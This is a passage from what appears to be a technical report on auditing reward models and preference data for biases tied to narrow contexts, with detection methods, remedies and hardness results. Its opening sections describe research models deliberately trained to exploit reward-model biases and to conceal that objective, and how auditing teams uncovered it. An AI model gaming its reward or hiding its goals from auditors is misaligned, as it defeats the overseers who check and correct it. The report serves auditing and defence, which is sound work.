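This denominator keeps unrelated requests from diluting the rate. If recipes made up 1% of requests and half of the recipes contained needless chocolate, the exploitation rate would be 50%, but only 0.5% of all answers would show the problem. The rate rose for the five held-out biases as well as for the 47 trained ones, so the model had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models favoured.

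The teams knew nothing about this training. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours before the key discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
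| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 without it | Failed |

The first three teams succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal activity. One researcher entered a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One feature represented reward-model biases, and the texts that activated it included the invented documents. This took 90 minutes.

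Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its strange habits, such as ending unrelated answers with a film recommendation. The team eventually gave the model this list and found the documents through the eighth most active feature.

Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply, styled as private notes, and let the model continue. Across hundreds of attempts, the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found one of the documents by searching for an invented person's name from a training example.

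Team 4 could observe only the model's behaviour, and it identified fewer than 15% of the 52 habits, or at most seven. Its failure supports the view that conversation alone is a poor way to find many narrow behaviours, since an auditor who never asks for a recipe will never see the model add chocolate to one. But only four teams took part, and they differed in skills and size. The model could also describe the Oxford study if asked about it, so conversation could in principle have revealed the necessary information.

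The three successes are limited evidence about preference data, because each team found texts that explicitly described the biases and could then list them easily. Real preference data contains no text stating that annotators favour Tarrowby on travel questions. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit descriptions may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with data, and that some techniques may work less well when a behaviour comes from more diffuse influences.

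### Testing each bias where it applies

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a public model. It measured ten of the biases, five from the training set and five held out. For each bias, Claude wrote 100 questions that gave the model an obvious opportunity to show it. For the chocolate bias, these were questions such as how to make authentic hummus. An AI judge then checked each answer for the bias.

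Every prompt in such a test falls inside the context, however rare that context is in ordinary use. The exploitation rates rose for both the trained and the held-out biases. Writing the questions requires a description of each bias, so the method can measure a suspected bias but can't find an unknown one. An auditor who suspected a feature less conspicuous than chocolate in hummus would also need matched prompts outside the context to learn how often the feature appears anyway.

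After being trained to conceal its objective, the replicated model almost never revealed it in conversation. Two techniques that had worked on the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts failed on the replicated one. But one internal feature became active when the model inserted a country's population, recommended a film or added needless decimals. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama model, without the invented documents.

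Such a feature could expose many narrow biases at once, because the model seems to have connected them through a single idea. If a model learned each bias separately, from ordinary labels, the biases would have no obvious reason to be connected this way. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run another game, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed the feature without knowing what to look for.

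### When matched pairs give false comfort

Even a correct matched-pair test can lead to the wrong conclusion about the policy. Hahm and colleagues tested four outside reward models that had not seen their biased data on 1,000 pairs of similar answers with and without the word "AI". All four usually preferred the version without it. But when the team used the same reward models for best-of-N sampling from the policy whose better answers tended to mention "AI", all four raised the share of answers with the word.

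| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher | Average score of the policy's answers with "AI" | Average score of its answers without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

In the matched pairs, adding "AI" lowered Skywork-Reward's score by 4.5 points on average. Among the answers the policy wrote, those with "AI" scored 31 points higher because they were much better in other ways. Best-of-N sampling picks the answer with the highest total score, so the small penalty for the word made little difference.

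A crossed test would have the same weakness. It would correctly show that these reward models did not favour "AI" when the prompt contained "can you", but the auditor might wrongly conclude that selection would not change how often the word appears. Matched pairs isolate a feature from everything that normally accompanies it. This helps show what a reward model favours, but optimisation acts on the feature together with whatever accompanies it in the policy's own answers.

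### A detector that needs no feature

Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the policy's answers without specifying the word "AI". Their policy wrote both good and bad answers to prompts containing "can you", so the detector looks for prompts whose answers fall into two groups with different rewards.

For each of 200 prompts, the team sampled 512 answers and recorded a language model's internal representation of each. They labelled each answer by whether its reward was in the higher or lower half. Using 256 of the answers, they found the direction in the representations that best separated the two halves, then projected the other 256 onto it. They used the dip test, a statistical test, to check whether those 256 formed more than one cluster. The detector flagged a prompt if the p-value was below 0.01.

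It flagged 50 of the 200 prompts for the biased policy and only two for an ordinary model. Its AUROC, another name for the AUC described earlier, was 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. Its precision was 0.44, so 44% of the flagged prompts contained the phrase. Its recall was 0.56, so it flagged 56% of the prompts that did. These figures determine the full results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
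|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains "can you" | 22 | 17 | 39 |
| Prompt does not contain it | 28 | 133 | 161 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The paper reports a false positive rate of 56%, but that number matches the share of flagged prompts that were flagged wrongly (28 of 50), which is usually called the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is normally the share of clean prompts that are flagged, here 28 of 161, or about 17%. The distinction matters when the context is rarer. With the same recall and a 17% false positive rate, only about 6% of flagged prompts would come from a context that covered 2% of prompts.

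Some of the 28 may not have been complete mistakes. The policy sometimes mentioned "AI" even without the phrase, so the detector could have found a real split in those cases. In other cases, none of the 512 answers contained "AI". Hahm and colleagues suggest that in those cases the reward model was separating better answers from worse ones for ordinary reasons.

The team looked for the trigger by counting phrases in the flagged prompts. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase, at 28 occurrences, but "of the" had 27 and "in the" had 26. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger would have to compare these counts with those in the unflagged prompts to see which phrase was unusually common.

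The detector suits a policy that still writes some answers with "AI" and some without. If training pushed the share with "AI" to 100%, there would be no second group to find. The detector also needs a lot of sampling, since 200 prompts required 102,400 answers.

### Why the policy's own answers matter

Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers has a limit that a larger or better set can't remove. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved this for a developer who edits a reward model to remove a bias and wants to certify that the edit worked. They distinguish four outcomes for the policy:

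- It improves, and no other unwanted feature changes.
- It improves, but another unwanted feature changes too.
- It fails to improve, and another unwanted feature changes.
- It gets worse without such a change, because the edit removed something useful.

The theorem covers any score computed from a fixed collection of prompts and answers, which the paper calls the audit distribution. Such a score may use the rewards before and after the edit, the features of every answer, and even each answer's true quality. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four cases in which all of this information is identical, so any such score is also identical, yet each case leads to a different one of the four outcomes. The cases differ only in the starting policy, which determines the answers the reward model has to choose between.

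A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives one point for naming Tarrowby and one point for sounding certain, and the developer removes the first bonus. Both starting policies below name Tarrowby in half of their answers and sound certain in half. In the first policy, the two features are unrelated. In the second, the answers that name Tarrowby are always cautious and the others always sound certain. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the formula for the best policy gives these rates:

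| Starting policy | Names Tarrowby, old reward | Names Tarrowby, edited reward | Sounds certain, old reward | Sounds certain, edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features unrelated | 88% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Brand goes with caution | 50% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

In the first case, the edit affects only the brand. In the second, the brand bonus had been offsetting the bonus for certainty, so removing it makes the policy sound certain far more often. In both cases, a test on fixed pairs would show that the brand bonus is gone and the certainty bonus hasn't changed.

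The effect also occurs outside constructed cases. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers in a real training run, the policy became overconfident. They also cite a study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

A second theorem shows that a developer can distinguish all four outcomes from the answers of two policies, one trained on the old reward and one on the edited reward. To do this, the developer must be able to measure the answers' true quality and must know which unwanted features to track, and preference data does not fully provide either. The paper recommends using the edited reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published remedies the team surveyed came with enough evidence to certify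 success.

The second theorem compares averages over all prompts, so a bias limited to a few prompts can again be diluted. If an edit made answers overconfident only on travel questions, and those were 2% of the prompts, even a 50-point rise on those questions would change the overall average by only 1 point. A feature can depend on the prompt as well as the answer, so a developer can track "sounds certain on a travel question" separately, but only if someone includes that combination in the list of features.

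An auditor can also run the crossed test on the policy's own answers. Suppose that before training, a policy names Tarrowby in 10% of its answers, both on travel questions and on others. After training, it names the brand in 45% of answers to travel questions and still 10% of the others. The rise is 35 points greater on travel questions, with a standard error of about 5 points if the auditor samples 200 answers to each kind of question before and after training. Unlike matched pairs, this comparison includes the effect of anything that accompanies the brand. If the brand also became more common on other questions, the auditor would have to report both rises, because the difference between them would not show that increase.

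## What helps once a biased context has been found?

The remedy depends on the cause of the bias. If the original annotators favoured Tarrowby, the developer can correct or discount their labels. If the travel answers that named Tarrowby gave better advice, the labels are right, and the developer needs good answers that don't name the brand.

The main remedies need different information:

| Remedy | About the context | About the feature |
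|---|---|---|
| Remove, reweight or relabel pairs | Which pairs fall in it | Which answers have it |
| Balance the feature | Which prompts fall in it | How to add it to an answer or take it out |
| Train for the worst group | A group label for every pair | Nothing |
| Adjust for annotators' shared bias | Which prompts fall in it | A test that software can run on every answer |
| Edit the reward model | How to recognise it when scoring | Examples with and without it |

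### Removing or relabelling pairs

The simplest remedy is to delete the 1,000 informative travel pairs. The reward model would then have no direct evidence about the brand on travel questions, and would probably carry over the even split from other contexts. It would also lose any information about packing in those pairs.

Deleting only some of the travel pairs may achieve little. If the software that recognises travel questions misses 50 of them, Tarrowby still wins about 75% of those, and no other travel pairs remain to contradict them. As in the list experiment described earlier, a small batch has more effect when no other data contradicts it.

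A gentler option is to keep all 250 pairs that Tarrowby lost and a random third of the 750 it won. If the Tarrowby answer leads by s points in quality, its odds of winning are 3eˢ with the bias and eˢ without it. Keeping a third of the wins divides the odds by 3, which removes the bias but preserves the effect of quality. Giving each win a weight of one third in the training loss does the same without discarding any pairs. If fresh labels showed that Tarrowby should win 60% of the time, the right weight would be one half.

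Relabelling keeps every pair but requires annotators the developer trusts. Swapping labels automatically is riskier. It worked for the refusals in Chatbot Arena because most of the affected labels were wrong in the same direction. But Tarrowby would have won about 500 of its 750 travel pairs without the bias, so swapping all 750 labels would leave it with no wins.

Some attempts to clean preference data may have overcorrected for length. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove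 that the curation was responsible.

### Balancing the feature

A developer can also add pairs in which the brand name predicts nothing. Each new pair contains one travel answer with the name and the same answer without it, and enters the dataset twice, with a different version marked as chosen each time. If g is the reward gap between the versions, the two copies have a combined loss of

$$-\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g),$$

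which is lowest when g is zero.

The original labels still favor Tarrowby. If the developer adds 1,000 such pairs, Tarrowby wins 1,750 of 3,000 comparisons, or 58%, and its bonus falls from 1.10 points to 0.34. Balancing therefore works better if the developer also reweights the biased pairs. Balancing is easy for a brand name but much harder for flattery, because flattery is difficult to remove without changing the rest of the answer.

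A method called RRM balances features that nobody has identified. It pairs the rejected answer to one prompt with the chosen answer to another, and marks the first as better because it addresses the first prompt. A plain packing list that lost its original comparison might then beat a Tarrowby answer about a different trip. Hahm and colleagues applied RRM to their dataset in which better answers tended to mention "AI". In pairs where only one answer mentioned it, that answer won 99.7% of the original pairs and 72% of the augmented ones, which is a large improvement but still far from balance.

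If a brand rarely appears outside travel answers, the developer would have to draw the replacement answers from other travel prompts, because answers to random prompts would hardly ever contain the brand's name.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs, so a context with 2% of the pairs has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss in whichever group the model fits worst. *TPO* (2026) sets it out for preference data by assigning each pair to a group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g for a model with parameters θ, the objective is

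$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the model and raising the weights q_g of the groups with high losses. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a version for preference data that also scales by group size, so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

Group DRO can help when a small group's labels are correct but the model has learned a habit from the majority that doesn't work for that group. Tarrowby's travel labels, however, are themselves biased. On comparisons between otherwise equal answers, a model that has learned the travel bonus has a loss of 0.56 on travel questions and 0.69 on the rest, so group DRO would shift weight away from travel. Even if it shifted weight towards travel, the model would learn the biased labels more thoroughly.

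Even with correct labels, a large model can memorise the examples in a small group. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, the model's training loss on that group is then low even though it still relies on the misleading pattern. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites research in which group DRO performed well on the worst group when combined with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit individual examples.

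### Adjusting for a bias that annotators share

BA-DPO, the method by Ferrara and colleagues whose model of annotators appeared earlier, adds the bias to the DPO loss so that the policy doesn't have to absorb it. For a pair judged by annotator k, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u + \theta_k (f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where u is the policy's implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers, θ_k is again the annotator's bias, and f again marks answers with the feature. Training fits the policy and the biases together. The developer then keeps only the policy.

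If the policy has no preference yet and the bias is 1.1, a pair Tarrowby won has a weight of 0.25 in the update and a pair it lost has a weight of 0.75. Ordinary DPO would give both 0.5. Tarrowby wins three travel pairs for every one it loses, so the adjusted weights make the wins and losses cancel.

The declared feature can depend on the prompt, so a developer can declare "names Tarrowby in answer to a travel question". Declaring only "names Tarrowby" would give a shared bias of about 0.02 and leave almost all of the travel bonus in the policy. Ferrara and colleagues did not test prompt-dependent features.

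The method was tested on planted and real biases. The planted biases used answers from UltraFeedback with signatures added. Sixty simulated annotators tended to favour first names associated with women. They also tended to favour names associated with Black people, although a third of them leaned against those names. The real bias was a preference for longer answers in MultiPref, where an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other won 73% of the time. The table gives results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The name columns show the probability that the model signs with each type of name.

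| Training method | Woman-coded name | Black-coded name | Average length on MultiPref, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 52% | 289 |
| DPO | 96% | 99% | 385 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 55% | 61% | 341 |
| BA-DPO, shared bias plus individual differences | 54% | 60% | 335 |
| Group DRO | 93% | 94% | 390 |
| EM-DPO | 92% | 70% | Not tested |

In this model and one with 8 billion parameters, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift in names, with no loss of quality as measured by a reward model. Group DRO removed 4% to 18%. It reweights the groups it is given, so it can do little about a preference that most of them share. EM-DPO trains separate policies for different types of annotator and mixes them. It removed 70% of the shift for Black-coded names by averaging policies with opposite biases.

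Using a separate bias for each annotator instead of one shared bias made almost no difference to the policy. A developer without annotator identifiers can therefore use the shared version, but won't be able to tell which annotators were responsible.

The length results are harder to judge because a longer answer is sometimes better. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in length that DPO caused, but nobody knows how much should have been removed. The team therefore compared how well each policy predicted new labels when the two answers differed in length and when they didn't. In the smaller model, DPO was 13 percentage points more accurate when the lengths differed. The gap was 2 points or less for BA-DPO and 12 for group DRO. R-DPO, which penalises length directly, reduced the average answer length to 311 tokens, but its gap was −4 points, which suggests it had begun to favour short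 answers.

BA-DPO corrects only the features that the developer declares. In a single run that declared only the woman-coded names, the probability of a Black-coded name stayed at 99%, and only 28% of the shift towards woman-coded names disappeared. Most of the names the policy used were both Black-coded and woman-coded, so the uncorrected bias towards Black-coded names also preserved most of the shift towards woman-coded names.

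The developer must also choose how common the feature should be, because the labels can't show how much of a shared preference is deserved. By default, BA-DPO's target is the starting policy's rate.

A developer can correct an already trained biased policy without collecting new labels. Ferrara and colleagues took answers from their DPO policy, swapped the names in the signatures, and trained the policy on the matched pairs with a fixed offset against the favoured names. This lowered the two probabilities from 96% and 99% to 50% and 47%. But in one run with nearly balanced probabilities, 69% of the signatures the policy wrote still had a Black woman's name, because the sampling settings concentrated its choices on a few names. A developer should therefore check the text users will see as well as the underlying probabilities.

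### Editing the reward model

An edit to the reward model avoids retraining it. *One Bias After Another* compares the model's internal activity on matched answers with and without a feature, and takes the average difference as the feature's direction, p. Before the model computes a score from its internal representation h, the edit removes the part that lies along p:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

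With p scaled to length 1, this reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position. Applying all three edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The approach failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing other problems.

The edit applies to every prompt. That would do little harm for Tarrowby, but removing a preference for lists everywhere could make the reward model worse at judging recipes. A developer could switch the edit on only for prompts in the biased context, if software can recognise them reliably.

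A correction fitted without regard to context can create a new gated bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers together. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest of the five reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, while on school mathematics all five favoured longer ones.

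Another option is to subtract a penalty from the score. The same team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100},$$

setting λ to 0, 4 or 8 and running each version four times. As the penalty increased, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
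| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Confidence and factual accuracy didn't change when the model was trained without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes extra words. A penalty on Tarrowby's name might similarly redirect training towards some other feature.

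### When the biased answers really are better

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models that are meant to resist misleading features without the developer having to name the feature or the context. InfoRM is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict the labels, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM uses the balancing method described above. The researchers trained each on the "AI" data and used it to train the policy with PPO. For comparison, the starting policy mentioned "AI" in 19% of its answers and would have a win rate of 0.50 against itself.

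| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | Above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

RRM and InfoRM limited the bias but also lost most of the improvement in quality. A reward model that had learned less from the data could produce the same pattern. To show that a method separates bias from quality, researchers would need to find less bias at the same win rate.

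This dataset also contains little that would help these methods remove the bias. The word "AI" predicts the labels extremely well, so InfoRM's training objective doesn't favor discarding it. WARM's component models all learn from the same data, so averaging them doesn't cancel the preference for "AI". On matched answers with similar content, the ordinary reward model preferred the "AI" version 77% of the time, compared with 87% for InfoRM, 97% for WARM and 63% for RRM.

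The team also tried five rounds of RLHF. After each round, they collected answers from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the new pairs to the old ones and trained a new reward model. They then used it to train the original policy again. The bias rose quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly in the fifth.

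By then, both answers mentioned "AI" in 65% of pairs, up from 3%, and the share in which only the chosen answer mentioned it had fallen from 41% to 17%. But when only one answer mentioned it, that answer still won 99.8% of the time. The extra rounds had made these informative pairs rarer without providing evidence against the word.

Even a perfect correction to the labels would not be enough. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's travel answers name Tarrowby, those answers are 2 points better because of their packing advice, and the biased labels add another 1.1 points for the name. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the best policy under the earlier formula names the brand in 98% of answers. Correcting the labels removes the 1.1 points, but this lowers the share only to 86%. To return it to 10%, the developer would also have to subtract the other 2 points, and training would then no longer favor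 the better advice.

The developer therefore has to change the answers, for example by removing the brand from the best travel answers and fine-tuning the starting policy on the edited versions before collecting new preferences. Hahm and colleagues' results support the principle, since selection did not amplify the bias when answers with and without "AI" were about equally good.

### What to record when collecting labels

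All of these remedies are easier if the developer can tell which pairs are affected. Six records cover most of the causes described earlier.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | Prompts from one website or customer may share a bias that topic labels don't capture |
| System prompt | OpenAI traced the goblins by separating ChatGPT's personality settings |
| Annotator, or AI judge and its instructions | An auditor can compare annotators and allow for correlation between one person's labels |
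| Batch | Guidelines, software and contractors may change from one batch to the next |
| Time of the label | Timestamps can reveal drift during a shift or show when a software fault began |
| Model that wrote each answer | A brand may win because one model names it often and also gives better advice |

When one group labels all the prompts on a topic, records alone can't separate the annotators' taste from the demands of the topic. Assigning prompts to annotators at random makes it possible to tell them apart. Suppose one of five contractors favours Tarrowby on travel questions, choosing it 75% of the time, while the other four are neutral. If that contractor labels all 1,000 informative travel pairs, the brand wins 750 and gets a bonus of 1.10 points. If the developer divides the pairs among the five at random, each contractor labels 200 and the brand wins about 550, for a bonus of only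 0.20 points.

The bias also becomes easier to trace, because the auditor can compare the contractor's 75% with the others' 50% on the same kind of question. That difference has a z-score of about 6. If several people judge each pair, random assignment also tends to link all the annotators through shared pairs, which Ferrara and colleagues' method requires to compare the annotators' biases.

Random assignment doesn't help with a bias that every annotator shares, such as one caused by the guidelines. Some prompts also can't be assigned to just any annotator, because they need particular skills or languages. For these, the developer can randomise among the qualified annotators and draw them from more than one contractor.

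## Can an audit show that no such bias remains?

No audit can show that no such bias remains. An audit can show that a bias above a certain size is unlikely for the features it tested in the contexts it covered. That size depends mainly on how many informative pairs there are in each context.

### Too many contexts to check

The earlier search combined 20 yes-or-no attributes up to three at a time, which gave 9,920 contexts. Testing one feature in all of them raises the Bonferroni threshold only from a z-score of 2.0 to about 4.6. The table adds the case where an auditor combines any number of the 20 attributes. The last column shows how many pairs Tarrowby would have to win, with no losses, for the audit to flag the context.

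| Contexts tested | Threshold z-score | Smallest shift reliably found with 250 pairs | Fewest pairs that could raise a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 9 points | 6 |
| 9,920 | 4.6 | 17 points | 19 |
| 3.5 billion | 6.8 | 24 points | 38 |

A bigger problem is that the smallest contexts contain too few pairs. If three unrelated attributes are each true of 5% of prompts, only about 6 of 50,000 informative pairs have a prompt with all three. Tarrowby could win all six, and an audit of 9,920 contexts would not flag that context.

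An audit that stops at three attributes also leaves some contexts out. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so checking either attribute alone finds no bias. The same can happen with 20 independent attributes that each split the prompts evenly. Suppose Tarrowby wins 75% of pairs when an odd number of the attributes are true and 25% when an even number are. Its win rate is then exactly 50% in all 9,920 contexts defined by one, two or three attributes.

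Annotators are unlikely to do that by accident, but someone planting a bias might do it deliberately. Simpler versions occur in practice. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) found, on four real datasets, that making a classifier fair on single attributes generally did poorly at making it fair on combinations of them.

### What a clean random sample proves

An auditor could ignore context and ask trusted people to check a random sample of labels. Suppose they check 3,000 pairs and find no wrong labels. If a share f of all labels were wrong, the probability of finding none would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when f is about 0.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

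But those wrong labels could all be in one context. Every label in a context with just under 0.1% of the pairs could be wrong without contradicting the result. If the context held 0.05% of the pairs, the sample would include none of them 22% of the time.

Spreading the checks evenly across strata can rule out a stratum whose labels are all wrong. If the auditor draws 15 pairs from each of 200 strata and finds no wrong labels, then with 95% confidence no stratum has more than about 42% wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 825 pairs from each stratum, or 165,000 checks in total.

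A biased label can also be acceptable. When two travel answers are equally good, either choice is reasonable, so a reviewer could approve all 1,000 of Tarrowby's travel labels. Asking reviewers to label the pairs again doesn't solve this if the auditor counts only how often they disagree with the original labels, because reviewers who choose at random between equally good answers will disagree about half the time, whether or not the original annotators favoured the brand.

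The direction of the disagreements reveals the bias. In 37.5% of the travel pairs, the original annotator chose Tarrowby and the reviewer didn't, while the reverse happened in 12.5%. An auditor has to count disagreements by feature and context because the overall error rate can look normal.

### Why no search is guaranteed to work

A computer can check 9,920 contexts easily, and could manage 3.5 billion. With 100 attributes, however, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, and the main difficulty is finding the biased one without checking them all. The amount of data is less of a problem, because the data needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of contexts, provided that the contexts are not too small.

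Kearns and colleagues proved that this is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a learner receives examples with one of two labels and a class of rules for predicting the labels, such as all combinations of some attributes. If some rule in the class has an error rate of at most ½ − ε, the learner must find one with an error rate of at most ½ − ε′. The learning is "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about how the labels arose, and "weak" because ε′ can be smaller than ε, so the rule found only has to beat a coin toss by some margin.

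The two problems are linked because a biased context gives a rule for predicting labels. Someone who predicts that Tarrowby will win on travel questions and lose on all others will be correct on 750 travel pairs and 24,500 of the rest, or 50.5% of all pairs. An algorithm that always found such a rule could be used to find biased contexts, and vice versa.

Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can do this for every dataset, even if the contexts are just combinations of yes-or-no attributes. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

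Auditing can be this hard even when the dataset isn't contrived. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) assumes that every feature follows a bell curve. It considers groups defined by whether a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold, which is a natural way to describe a region of an embedding space. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit of all such groups. The paper does give an efficient approximation for groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, so that each group contains half of it.

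Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, then showed that even in this easier case, with d features, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error that shrinks appreciably faster than 1/√(log d). Their proof assumes that systems of equations containing small random errors are hard to solve. Each of these groups holds half of the data, so the problem can be hard even when biased contexts aren't rare.

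These are worst-case results, and ordinary methods often do well on real data. The equivalence that Kearns and colleagues proved also applies to each dataset separately, so an auditor can search a dataset with any learning method that works on it. They used simple regression to audit groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset about communities and crime.

When such a search finds a biased context, the auditor can confirm it by counting wins in held-back data. A search that finds nothing may have missed a biased context, or there may be none. A test with planted biases, like the one proposed earlier, would show how often the method finds contexts like the planted ones, but not whether it finds every possible context.

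The guarantee also depends on how an auditor measures unfairness. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's difference from the overall rate by the group's share of the data. Tarrowby's travel win rate is 24.5 points above its overall rate, but travel makes up only 2% of the pairs, so the product is about 0.5 points. Even with a perfect search, an audit with a tolerance of 1 point would pass the dataset.

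### What multicalibration guarantees

A predictor is calibrated if Tarrowby wins about 70% of the pairs in which the predictor gives it a 70% chance. A predictor can be calibrated overall and still be wrong in particular contexts. One that gives every pair a 50.5% chance, for example, is calibrated on Tarrowby's dataset but badly wrong about travel.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stronger condition called multicalibration. The developer chooses a class of contexts, which may overlap, and the predictor must be approximately calibrated in each of them. The paper's algorithm searches for a context and a prediction level where the average prediction is off by more than a tolerance α. It corrects those predictions and repeats the search until it finds no more such errors.

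The guarantee covers only contexts in the chosen class that contain at least a minimum share of the data. For a fixed tolerance and minimum share, the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of contexts, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of contexts. Going from 9,920 contexts to 3.5 billion therefore requires about 2.4 times as much data and about 350,000 times as much running time. Faster methods exist for some classes, but in general the problem is again as hard as weak agnostic learning.

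Multicalibration doesn't guarantee that the labels are fair. A reward model multicalibrated on Tarrowby's labels would correctly predict that the brand wins 75% of travel pairs, and so would reproduce the bias. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method addresses discrimination introduced while learning from data, not unfairness already in the data. To rule out a bias in the labels, the developer would have to calibrate against fresh labels from trusted people, with enough labels in every context.

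The same procedure can help an auditor search the original labels. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version used at Meta that needs a list of features but no list of groups. It trains decision trees to correct an existing predictor, feeds the corrected predictions into the next round, and stops when the average error on held-out data no longer falls. If the starting predictor gave every pair a 50.5% chance, training the trees could reveal that travel pairs need a large correction.

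MCGrad is part of hundreds of Meta's production models. In live tests, it did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than a standard correction that ignores context. This is good evidence that heuristic searches find real errors in large datasets, but it doesn't show that they find all of them. MCGrad stops based on the average error, which a correction in a tiny context may barely change.

### Biases that an auditor can detect but not locate

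Sometimes the data can show that some strata are biased but not which ones. The statistician John Tukey told a story about a young researcher who ran 250 tests and reported that 11 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would have produced about 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is surprising, and called this higher criticism.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea to every significance level. If F(α) is the share of n tests with a p-value of at most α, their statistic is

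$$HC = \max_{0<\alpha\le 1/2} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(F(\alpha)-\alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

Suppose a preference collection has 10,000 strata with 100 informative pairs each, and Tarrowby wins 60% of the pairs in 100 of the strata and 50% in the rest. The biased strata have an average z-score of 2.0. A test with a Bonferroni correction would flag fewer than one of them on average.

With the bias, about 29 strata have a z-score above 3, compared with about 13.5 without it. The excess is 4.3 standard deviations. Simulations in Donoho and Jin (2014), *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, put the 5% critical value for higher criticism at about 3.2 for this many tests, if the statistic leaves out the very smallest p-values. Higher criticism would therefore usually detect the bias. But about 13 of those 29 strata exceed 3 by chance, and the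 auditor can't tell which.

The auditor could then have the same annotators label 400 new informative pairs in each of the 29 strata. That would take 11,600 labels and identify most of the 16 or so strata that are really biased, but the other 84 biased strata would remain undetected.

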